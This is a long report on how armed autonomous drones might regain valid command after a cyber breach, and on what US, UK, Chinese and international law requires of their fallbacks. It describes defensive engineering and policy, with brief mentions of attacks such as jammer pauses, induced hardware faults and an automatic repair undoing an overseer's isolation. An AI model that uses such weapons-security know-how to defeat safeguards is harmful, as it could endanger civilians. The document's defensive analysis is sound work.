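Some researchers do allow for an attacker. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), an opponent can disturb the machine's surroundings to make it violate its constraints, as an enemy might with decoys. *TCRL* (2026) deals with false sensor readings, but its safety constraint covers only errors up to a size chosen in advance. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies software that repeatedly chooses between options, reviews earlier methods for coping with corrupted data.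 Those methods limit how much reward the software loses but don't address whether it satisfies its constraints.

No published test seems to cover an intruder who rewrites the safety limit itself. For now, a designer can rely on these guarantees only if the breach can't reach the limit, the cost measure or the fallback.

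## How can valid command be restored after a breach?

A breached weapon may be mechanically sound, and its operators will usually want it back. Before it can attack again, they have to check or replace everything the intruder could have changed, in an order that never relies on a part they haven't checked yet. There seems to be no published routine for doing this with an armed machine. Engineers have developed most of the individual steps, though, mainly for unarmed drones and robots. A sensible order would be:

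1. Block the weapon from firing, by a path that doesn't depend on the suspect computer.
2. Stop accepting orders over the suspect link.
3. Restart the computer from a protected copy of its software.
4. Prove to the controller what software is now running.
5. Replace any keys the intruder may have copied.
6. Have the weapon and the controller prove their identities to each other.
7. Load a newly signed mission.
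8. Get a human to confirm the mission, and only then lift the block.

The weapon can carry out the first three steps by itself. The rest need a working link to a genuine controller.

### Blocking the weapon and the link

The block on firing comes first because the later steps take time, and the intruder may still control the computer. A program on that computer would be a poor block, since the intruder could turn it off. The Department of Defense guide describes a sturdier method, keeping electrical power from the firing circuit until as late as possible, as protection against short circuits. A separate power switch would also stop an intruder who controlled the software but couldn't reach the switch.

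The guide also advises against originating both the arming and firing messages on board the machine that launches the weapon, so that a corrupted computer can't complete the sequence alone. But for a weapon meant to attack without a link, following this advice requires someone to send the arming message in advance. If the breach comes after that, the arming step is already complete.

*Ringmaster* (2026) tests a cheaper kind of separation, in which a drone's critical devices are controlled from a protected area of the chip that the main operating system can't access. Without this protection, any program on the drone's companion computer could crash the drone by sending a forced command to disarm it. With the obstacle sensor and route planner inside the protected area, the researchers couldn't make the drone hit an obstacle, even by crashing the whole operating system. The drone was unarmed,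 but the protected area could also hold a mechanism that blocks firing. An attack on the chip itself might still defeat this protection. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) reports that deliberately induced hardware faults can bypass a drone's safety mechanisms without setting off a software alarm.

Next, the weapon stops accepting orders over the suspect link. If it has only one radio, this also cuts off its real operator, and an enemy could cause that on purpose by sending forged orders crude enough to be detected. A second receiver that accepts only stop and recovery messages would help, unless the enemy jams that too.

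Automatic repairs can undo the isolation. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating software agents, gives the example of a supervisor that cuts a relay to stop the agents from sending dispatches. A repair program detects only a broken link and builds another relay, so the dispatches can resume. Drones that pass messages to one another could likewise carry an intruder's orders around a link that the operators had just closed. One remedy in the paper is to let the repair program propose new connections but require approval from a separate process that the agents can't modify.

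### Restarting from a clean copy

Under precept DSP-7 of the Department of Defense guide, a machine that starts or restarts must establish a known, confirmed safe state. At power-up it should check that its mission data are valid and keep its propulsion and weapons off. That works for a vehicle in a depot, but an aircraft in flight needs its engine, so its mission computer has to be able to restart while another system keeps the aircraft in the air. The guide allows for this by recommending that individual functions can be restarted separately.

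Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, measured how well restarting works on a laboratory helicopter rig. The original software sits in read-only memory, and a separate timer forces each restart. After each restart, the computer briefly keeps its network connections closed while a simple controller steadies the helicopter. During this time, the computer calculates how long an intruder could have full control without being able to crash the helicopter, and sets the timer accordingly. It can set the timer only once per restart, so an intruder who arrives later can't postpone the next one.

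Rebooting the helicopter's control system took 0.39 seconds, and the longest safe interval before the next restart was 1.23 seconds. On average, the main controller would be available only 64.3% of the time. In the harshest test, the attacker turned off the helicopter's fans as soon as the connections reopened after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress along its route. A simulated warehouse heating system, whose temperature changes slowly, could safely wait up to 6,235 seconds between restarts, and its controller was available 99.9% of the time.

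This method works because a helicopter takes time to fall. Firing a weapon takes almost no time, so an intruder with 1.23 seconds of control could probably fire it. Restarting can keep an aircraft in the air, but it doesn't replace the firing block.

Abdi and colleagues also point out that a restart leaves the original flaw in place, so the intruder may get back in the same way. *FIRED* (2017) proposes changing something about the software at every reset, such as where it keeps its data in memory, so that the attacker has to work out a new attack each time. In tests, a quadcopter tolerated resets as often as once a second. But it can calibrate its sensors only on the ground, so it has to carry the calibration data through each reset in flight. A weapon would likewise have to carry its mission through a reset. If the restarted computer reloads the mission from memory that the intruder could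 write to, it may reload the intruder's changes as well.

Restoring a saved copy of the software may not remove a breach, because the copy itself may have been tampered with. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023), a drone saves a copy of its running software before it connects to the network, and a protected timer later restores that copy. The researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the software before it is saved. If someone had installed a tampered update before take-off, every restart would restore the tampered version.

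Restarting may also be too slow. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) argue in *Chameleon* that it doesn't suit safety-critical vehicles. Their system replaces the compromised part of the software with a machine-learning model that imitates it but is unlikely to share its flaw. Over five missions under attack, vehicles using the system missed their destinations by an average of 7.8 metres, compared with 48.2 metres for a method that substitutes default values. The system may keep a breached aircraft on course, but it doesn't cover attacks that change only data, which would include altering a target list.

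### Proving what software is running

After the restart, the controller needs evidence that the weapon is running the right software. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes attestation, in which a machine gives a verifier evidence of its identity and integrity. In a typical design, the controller sends the weapon a random number. A protected part of the weapon's chip computes a hash of the software, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that the main computer can't read. The controller checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version's hash.

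The random number stops an intruder from replaying a good report recorded before the breach. The survey lists other ways to defeat attestation, including bypassing the checks at start-up and compromising the system that verifies the reports. Attestation can also fail if the radio link is unreliable, which is a serious weakness for a weapon whose radio may be jammed. Still, the HACMS research programme built a small experimental drone that used attestation, so the method doesn't require a large aircraft.

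If the hash in an attestation report covers the autopilot but not the mission data, a weapon with an extra entry in its target list will still pass. The report also describes the software at only one moment, and an intruder could return a minute later through the flaw that the restart didn't fix. In mutual attestation, the controller also sends a report on its own software, which helps if the intruder got in through the ground station.

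### Replacing keys and proving identity

If an intruder may have copied the operator's key, a signature made with it is weak evidence that the operator sent the command. The operator can't safely use the old key to send a new one, because the intruder could do the same with a key of their own. Designers can prepare for this by storing a second public key on each weapon before launch. The matching private key stays offline at a headquarters, which uses it only to sign replacements for the operators' ordinary keys. If the intruder gets that key too, signatures can no longer distinguish the rightful owner from the intruder, and someone will have to load new keys onto the weapon by hand.

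The weapon and the controller can then challenge each other. The controller sends a fresh random number. The weapon signs it and returns it with its own random number, which the controller signs. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange fails because the numbers have changed. However, if the weapon produced the same sequence of "random" numbers after every restart, an eavesdropper could reuse one of the controller's old answers.

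A weapon must hold a secret to prove its identity, and an enemy who captures the weapon may also get the secret. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences in the chip. Cutting into the circuit destroys it, but an enemy who captures the drone intact can run the circuit and recover the drone's secret. The enemy learns nothing about the secrets of other drones. The captured drone can pass as genuine until the ground station detects the capture and adds it to a list of drones that the others reject.

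### A new mission and two messages

The operator of the drone in the opening example should send it a new mission rather than reload the old one, because the drone's signed copy may be out of date. In the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, each signed mission carries a number that stops an enemy who records the mission from reusing it after it has ended. Before signing, the operator sees the mission laid out field by field, with the riskier permissions highlighted.

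An intruder may control that display, as testers did in the GAO case described earlier, and could show the operator one target list but submit another for signature. The operator could catch this by having the weapon send the list it received back to a separate device.

Precept DSP-10 in the Department of Defense guide recommends that any safety-significant command require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order. For arming and firing, the guide adds that each message should come from a separate action by the controller. After a breach, the first message could load the mission, and the second could lift the firing block once a human has compared the loaded mission with what the commander ordered.

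Requiring two messages protects well against accidents. If an operator sent each one by mistake once in 1,000 times, and the mistakes were independent, the operator would send both by mistake once in a million times. But a thief with the operator's key can send both. Chepuri and Srivastava address theft by requiring several people with separate keys to approve a high-risk mission.

Additional approvals take time, but the Department of Defense guide also says operators need to be able to take control of a compromised machine quickly. A designer can reduce this conflict by letting the operator regain control of flight first and weapons last. An impostor with the operator's key could then steer or even crash the aircraft, but couldn't fire its weapons without the other approvers.

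### Nuclear locks and limited tries

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for a weapon that stays locked until someone proves their authority. Many US nuclear weapons have had a permissive action link, a coded lock designed to prevent unauthorised use. According to a table on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, several types lock out the user after a limited number of tries, including later versions of a four-digit lock and two types of six-digit lock. With a hypothetical limit of five tries, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock and a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening a six-digit one.

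A limit on wrong codes suits drones less well than nuclear weapons. An intruder normally has to reach a nuclear weapon, or the aircraft carrying it, to try codes on it, whereas anyone with a suitable transmitter can send wrong codes to a drone. If five wrong codes locked everyone out, an enemy could easily keep the drone's real operator from regaining command. Digital signatures are practically impossible to guess, so they mostly remove the need for a limit. A limit still makes sense for short codes that people type, provided a lockout leaves the weapon disarmed and still able to receive a stop order.

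A modern nuclear weapon needs both a correct code from its users and physical evidence of a real delivery before it can detonate. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes sensors that prevent detonation unless they detect the effects of delivery, such as acceleration and a period of free fall, in the right sequence and within set limits.

### When should permission to attack return?

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers a weapon that circles over an approved area looking for targets. It loses its link, its navigation becomes unreliable, and it correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then it receives one clean position update, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the weapon immediately regains full permission.

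His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." One failed condition removes a permission. Restoring it takes evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or a combination of these. *From Emergence to Reversibility* similarly concludes that stopping a software agent needs less evidence than restarting it. Precept DSP-7 has some of the same asymmetry. A machine should verify that it is in a safe state before it changes modes, but it may skip the check if the new mode is safer.

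The asymmetry exists because regaining permission too early usually does more harm than regaining it too late. A weapon that regains permission too late may miss a target, but one that regains it too early may attack a bus. For a system defending a base against a wave of missiles, a delay could also kill people, so Oktenli doesn't propose a single waiting time. He wants developers to declare a recovery rule in advance for each type of weapon.

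Without such a rule, interference can lead to what he calls "permission flapping". Suppose a weapon may attack only if its software's confidence in its position is at least 80%, and interference makes that figure vary between 78% and 82%. The weapon will gain and lose permission every few seconds, and it may attack during one of the brief periods when it has permission. Thermostats avoid a similar problem through hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A heater that comes on at 18 degrees and goes off at 21 won't keep switching on and off when the room is around 19.5. Similarly, the weapon could lose permission below 80% and regain it only after 30 seconds above 90%.

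Oktenli would also tie each approval to the evidence it was based on. If an operator approved an attack on a truck and the camera then lost track of it, the approval would lapse, even if the software found a similar truck a moment later. A change in the software version, the navigation data or the rules would also cancel the approval.

*Matoi* (2026), a system for authorising software agents, applies a related idea to authority. It numbers each period of authority and starts a new one whenever authority changes, including when someone reinstates it. If a commander withdraws a controller's authority during period 7 and later restores it, the withdrawal starts period 8 and the restoration starts period 9, so an approval from period 7 remains invalid. Unlike an old approval, old evidence about the surroundings can become usable again if the facts change and then change back. The system also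 repeats its checks after a restart, because a saved record of an approval doesn't count as a current approval.

This distinction matters most if the breach affected the orders. An hour of clean satellite readings is good evidence that navigation works, but it doesn't show who wrote the target list.

### How many clean readings are enough?

An invented example shows how much it helps to wait for persistent evidence, and where that stops working. A weapon under jamming checks its satellite signal once a second. By chance, 10% of the samples look clean, and each is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance that a sample looks clean and the rule requires *n* clean samples in a row, the average wait in seconds is:

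*average wait = (1 − pⁿ) ÷ (pⁿ × (1 − p))*

| Clean samples required in a row | Average time until permission returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 110 seconds |
| 3 | 18.5 minutes |
| 5 | 31 hours |

The 31-hour figure depends heavily on the samples being independent. Real interference often comes and goes in stretches, for instance when a hill briefly shields a drone from the jammer. Suppose 10% of samples are still clean overall, but a clean sample is followed by another 80% of the time. Starting from a jammed sample, it then takes only about two minutes on average to get five clean ones in a row.

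An enemy who understands the rule can satisfy it deliberately by pausing the jammer. A five-second pause satisfies both the one-sample and the five-sample rule. Requiring 60 samples would force the enemy to pause for a minute, but it would also delay every genuine recovery by a minute. The enemy might want the weapon to regain permission if they had placed decoys beside a clinic or planned to send false position signals during the pause. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

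Evidence from a second, independent source is more useful than more readings from the first. The weapon could check its satellite position against landmarks in its camera view and also require a freshly signed message from its operator. A second satellite receiver would add little, because the same jammer would probably affect both.

Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule. They would check whether jamming and decoys fool the recognition software, and also plot what the weapon is permitted to do at each moment of the attack. The plot would show whether permission returned too early, whether pulses of jamming made it switch on and off repeatedly, and whether evidence from before a software change still counted afterward. For the five-sample rule, a tester might pause the jammer for four seconds, then five, then six. Oktenli's article is a proposal and reports no test results, and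 there seems to be no public data on how fielded weapons regain their permissions.

### When no controller can be reached

A weapon without a link can still block its firing circuit, restart, and check the signature on a stored mission. But it can't prove to anyone what software it is running, receive new keys, or get human confirmation. It also can't learn of a cancelled key or a ceasefire. *From Emergence to Reversibility* treats continued restriction as the correct outcome when there isn't enough evidence to justify a restart. For a weapon with a suspected breach, this would mean not being allowed to attack for the rest of the flight, even though an enemy could then keep it harmless by jamming it.

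That rule works only if the weapon's software has noticed the breach, but permissions that expire help even when it hasn't. An operator's approval lapses after a set time unless the operator renews it, so the operator can withdraw it by letting it expire. The Department of Defense guide advises designers to consider an expiry time for every safety-significant command, in addition to the one for human-selected targets mentioned earlier. It also suggests limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid. Otherwise, an order to fire could wait in a relay and reach the weapon an hour later, when the link returned.

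How long an approval should last depends on the task. In the earlier target-lock example, the drone needed 36 seconds to reach a truck its operator had marked. A one-minute approval would give it time to finish that attack, but if it lost the truck, it could not keep searching for half an hour. A weapon that searches a large area might need an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, it could travel 100 kilometres in that time, compared with 1.7 kilometres in one minute, so a long approval also needs a reliable geographic boundary.

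Renewals make short approvals practical on long missions. Suppose each approval lasts ten minutes and the ground station renews it every minute. The link can then fail for nine minutes without interrupting the mission. If it never returns, the weapon loses its permission within ten minutes. But automatic renewals are weak evidence that any human still wants the attack.

An expiry time also needs a clock that an intruder can't turn back. Satellite time is a poor choice because false signals can change it. The separate timer designed by Abdi and colleagues is closer to what a weapon needs, since the main computer can't alter it once it is running. But the computer can set the timer again after a restart, so every restart should cancel the weapon's permission to attack.

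Expiry limits how long a weapon stays dangerous once nobody can reach it. For a weapon with no communications link, such as the captured V2U described earlier, an expiry time set before launch is the only way its operators can withdraw permission to attack. Expiry won't stop an attack that happens before the time runs out, or an intruder who holds a valid key and can send renewals.

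## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty or published national policy seems to specify what a weapon must do once someone has corrupted its orders. The closest rules cover lost communications, limits on attacks and protection against intruders, and many of them are in the US directive on autonomous weapons.

### The US rule on lost communications

As first issued in November 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If communications failed or became unreliable, such a weapon must not select and attack a target unless "an authorized human operator" had already selected it. Target lock would satisfy this rule, because the operator marks the target before the link drops. A drone would violate the rule if it lost sight of the marked truck and attacked a similar one nearby.

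The 2012 directive allowed weapons that choose new targets after losing contact only if three senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version leaves the rule out. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, announced for the department that the core of the directive was unchanged. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reviewed the new text clause by clause in *NOTEWORTHY* and commented on the changes he considered most significant, but he didn't mention this omission.

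The drafters may have thought the rule was redundant. Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it still needs approval.

However, the new test depends on what the designers intended, whereas the old rule covered anything the weapon might do after losing contact. If a breach emptied a drone's target list and its software treated the empty list as "no restriction", the resulting mode wouldn't trigger a senior review, because nobody intended it. The designers' general duty to reduce unintended engagements would still apply.

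The directive may soon change again, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update and annual reviews after that. Its order calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Rewriting a target list would presumably count as a material modification. The order defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from attacks on AI systems, but its public text gives no instructions on how to respond, though a planned classified annex might.

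### Finish within the limits, stop, or ask

Under both versions of the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must end the attack or get a human's input before continuing. The only limit in the 2012 version was time, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography", which would rule out open exploration with live weapons.

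Suppose a commander permits a weapon to attack a column of vehicles inside a certain valley before 14:00. If the column is still out of reach at 14:00, or drives out of the valley, the weapon has to stop or ask an operator for input. The 2023 version changed the 2012 wording from "seek" input to "obtain" input. A weapon with a dead link can't obtain input, so it has to stop.

The duty concerns the attack and doesn't specify where the machine should go next. A drone could therefore comply by disarming itself and exploring, as long as it doesn't attack anything.

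A breach can also make a weapon violate the duty while its software records full compliance. The weapon must respect the limits the commander and operator intended, but its software has only a stored copy of them. In the opening example, the stored boundary of the permitted area had moved several kilometres. The software would classify an attack just inside the false boundary as permitted, even if it was well outside the real one.

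Asking the operator creates another difficulty, because the 2023 directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The definition doesn't mention authority, so an intruder at a captured ground station fits it. The drafters clearly didn't mean to include intruders, since elsewhere they treat unauthorised parties as a threat. But a weapon programmed to follow the definition literally would accept an intruder's answer.

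### Does the directive cover corrupted orders?

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons treats a breach mainly as something to prevent. The 2012 version required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version broadened this to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". An intruder who changes one entry in a target list has interfered with the weapon without necessarily taking control of it.

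The directive's 2012 definition of failure, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, already included jamming and spoofing as causes. The 2023 definition adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. If a fallback that disarms the weapon led to one unintended attack in 10,000 sorties, and one that continues the mission led to ten, the directive wouldn't automatically require disarming.

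| US rule | After a lost link | After someone corrupts the orders |
|---|---|---|
| No new targets after lost communications (2012 only, semi-autonomous weapons) | Applies directly | Doesn't apply while the link works |
| End the attack or obtain an operator's input | The weapon must stop, because it can't obtain input | Applies, but the software may be checking false limits or asking an intruder |
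| Design against interference | Covers jamming | Covers intrusion, but doesn't prescribe a response |
| Be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways | Hard to do without a link | Possible if the genuine operator can still reach the weapon |

The directive applies to armed drones but not to unarmed vehicles. It therefore doesn't cover an unarmed scout that explores after a breach, even if the scout sends target locations to armed drones.

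### Testing and approval

A weapon must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre notes that testing and training were supposed to "ensure" this under the 2012 directive, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". Testers must also run repeated cyber tests to check that the weapon can survive an attack on its software. The department's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in more detail.

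The directive's rules on "operating states" matter most for fallbacks. After the initial operational tests, the department's testing director can order more tests for any new or revised state, and can require a new test of the whole system if the changes affect how it moves between states. A fallback mode is an operating state, and adding one can create many new transitions. A weapon with six states has 30 possible transitions between them (6 × 5), and adding an exploring state raises this to 42. Several of the 12 new transitions could be dangerous, such as going straight from exploring to attacking.

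Before fielding, officials must also verify that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would help after a breach, but an intruder could use it too, so it needs at least as much protection as the mission file.

Officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Scharre calls the addition of this requirement "particularly consequential". A software update that replaced "return to base" with "explore" might require new approval.

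In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review. Scharre notes that any one of the reviewing officials can now request a waiver, whereas in 2012 all three had to. The 2023 waiver clause omits the 2012 rule that legal reviews can't be waived, but a separate paragraph still requires them for every weapon.

The US military faces some pressure to move faster. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within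 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A new fallback would probably count as such a change, but someone has to notice and report it.

### British and Chinese policy

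In its policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. People can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's operating limits beforehand instead of supervising it live. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at a very fast missile before any human could react.

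This is sensible for a ship under attack, but it makes the policy vulnerable to this kind of breach. If human involvement consists of setting limits beforehand, an intruder who rewrites the limits also removes the human involvement. Both the British policy and the US directive depend on the stored values being genuine, and neither specifies a fallback for when they aren't.

A position paper that China submitted to the UN talks in 2022 comes closer to addressing the problem. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that are lethal, operate entirely without human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

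The proposed ban is very narrow because a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. A drone cut off from its operator by jamming fails the requirement that it can be suspended at any time, so it isn't clearly acceptable. But it was under human control when it took off and might not learn anything, so it isn't unacceptable either. Most breached weapons would probably fall between the two categories.

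### How the law of war applies to a fallback

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The principle still applies when a weapon is in fallback mode.

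The rules on precautions require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to minimise harm to civilians. If planners know that the enemy jams links every day, they know their drone may well use its fallback. The choice of fallback is then part of the choice of method, and the planners have to justify it before launch.

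Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Once the link is lost, this may not become apparent to anyone, because the operator can't see the target and the software may not recognise a civilian. Some lawyers would conclude that the duty doesn't arise. Others would answer that planners can't avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that leaves nobody able to fulfil it. The second view is more persuasive for an hour-long search than for target lock, where the operator last saw the target perhaps 30 seconds before impact.

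Article 36 requires each state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its 1987 commentary that reviewers should consider the weapon's normal expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. A lost-link fallback is part of expected use in a war with heavy jamming, so reviewers should examine it. A hostile takeover is harder to classify because it resembles misuse. But a programmed response to a suspected takeover is a planned function of the weapon, so it belongs in the review.

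The reviewers would need to know what the weapon does when its target list is empty, its boundary is wrong or its operator's identity is in doubt. A review that covers only the planned mission could approve a weapon whose fallback behavior is unlawful.

### Who answers for an attack after a breach?

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. If a memory fault corrupts a drone's target list and the drone hits a bus, the state that launched it can't escape responsibility simply by blaming the computer. Lawyers disagree about whether a malfunction violates the principle of distinction, since nobody chose to attack civilians. It may be easier to show that the state failed to take feasible precautions, perhaps by skipping a test or not turning on message signing.

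If agents of another state take over the drone and direct it at the bus, their state is responsible for the attack under the general rules on state responsibility. The state that owns the drone might still be responsible for its own poor precautions. It could plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligations. That defence fails if the event was due partly to the owner state's own conduct. A military would also struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseen when its own testers had broken into similar weapons years earlier.

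Individual criminal responsibility under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who launched the drone in good faith probably committed no war crime, while an intruder who deliberately sent it towards civilians probably did. A commander who knew about the breach and left the drone searching when they could have disarmed it is at much greater risk of conviction than the operator, but conviction isn't certain, because international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough.

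All of this depends on knowing who changed what. The US directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but a log on the breached computer is weak evidence because the intruder may have edited it. A drone that crashes or destroys itself may leave no log. Designers could reduce these problems by having the drone send records to the ground while the link works, or store them in memory that the main computer can add to but not alter.

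### Mines that must become harmless

States have twice agreed on specific rules for weapons that their users no longer control. The older rules are in the Hague Convention of 1907 on underwater contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them:

- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
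- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

An anchored mine stays in an area that someone chose. Once it drifts, it can hit any ship, including a neutral or friendly one, so the rule requires it to become harmless as soon as the chosen area no longer limits what it can hit. The same reasoning applies to a drone that leaves its approved area or no longer has a trustworthy record of where that area is.

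The second precedent is the 1996 version of a UN protocol on mines (Amended Protocol II), which covers mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

The backup, self-deactivation, is the more useful model for a breached weapon. The protocol defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A mine with a flat battery can't explode, whatever its software does, and an intruder can't recharge the battery by radio. A designer could similarly power a drone's firing circuit from a small separate battery that lasts slightly longer than the mission.

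The same protocol has a looser rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They must, to the extent feasible, have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. That qualifier gives states a lot of discretion, and they could easily adopt similar wording for autonomous weapons.

These rules are only precedents, since none of them applies to drones. A mine is also a simpler case because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it can become harmless where it is. But the rules show that states can agree on what a weapon must do after its users lose control of it, and can even set numerical requirements.

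### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the 1996 mine protocol. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. One of them is that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists could obtain the weapons.

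Under that principle, states should consider safeguards against the threat while developing or acquiring a weapon, but they don't have to adopt any. The principle doesn't cover what the weapon should do if the safeguards fail. Another principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine.

In 2023 the group of government experts that runs the talks agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are largely the command parameters described at the start, so a breach could remove them all at once.

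The treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the experts two years to draft an instrument. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

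The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Whether this would ban a weapon that explores with live weapons after a breach depends on how the treaty defines "unpredictable". The weapon might be predictable on its normal missions, so the drafters would need to specify that predictability must also be judged in fallback modes.

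### Is existing law enough?

The ICRC points to a UN General Assembly committee resolution, approved the month before the conference, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The history of the US directive supports making that instrument binding. A government can change its own policy whenever it likes, and the explicit US rule on lost communications disappeared in 2023 with little public comment. A treaty rule would be harder to drop and could set a minimum standard, whereas existing law relies on words such as "feasible" that each military interprets for itself.

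Russia and some other states have argued that existing law is sufficient. It already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon and requires precautions and reviews, so a new treaty might add little except disputes over definitions. Technology also changes quickly. A treaty written in 2010 might well have required drones to return to base when they lost their link, but that rule would send a drone with a corrupted base location to the wrong place.

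Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector can look for a self-destruct mechanism in a mine, but a drone's fallback is mostly software, which its owner can change in minutes after the inspection. States would be reluctant to show inspectors the code anyway, because an enemy who knew the fallback could exploit it.

The argument from existing law is strongest for the basic principles, since an attack on a bus is just as unlawful when the drone is in fallback mode. The argument is weaker for design, because two careful militaries could apply the same principles and build opposite fallbacks, one that disarms after a suspected breach and one that keeps searching. The mine rules dealt with a similar gap by requiring that the weapon become harmless within a set time and leaving the mechanism largely to engineers. A comparable rule for drones would stay current longer than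 one that prescribed a route home. If it also required a physical cut-off such as the separate battery, inspectors could examine hardware as well as code.

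## Which fallback should a designer choose, and what should enforce it?

The law leaves the choice of fallback largely to designers, and every option has a drawback. A cautious fallback could end hundreds of sound missions because of false alarms, while a less cautious one could let a compromised weapon keep operating.

The table assumes that the weapon disarms first, unless it continues its mission or destroys itself. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

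| Fallback | Harm if the alarm is false | Harm if the breach is real | Dependence on data that may be corrupted | Ease of testing | Value to an enemy who triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or land | Lost mission, possible capture | Low, unless the machine blocks a road or lands on someone | Very low | Easy | High, because the enemy can collect the machine |
| Return | Lost mission | Low if the route is genuine | High (route and position) | Fairly easy | Moderate, because the machine may reveal its base |
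| Wait | Delay and used fuel | Low until fuel runs out | Low | Easy | Moderate, because the machine is easy to hit |
| Continue | None | Highest | Total | As hard as testing the whole mission | Low, unless the enemy has changed the orders |
| Observe | Delay | Low, apart from false reports | Low | Fairly easy | Low to moderate, because decoys can mislead the sensors |
| Explore | Lost mission, straying, likely capture | Low if the weapon stays disarmed, high if it doesn't | Moderate (map and limits) | Very hard | High, because the enemy can arrange what the machine finds |
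| Self-destruct | Lost weapon, dangerous debris | Low over empty ground | Low for the explosion, high for choosing a safe place | Hard, because each full test destroys a weapon | High, because a false alarm destroys the weapon |

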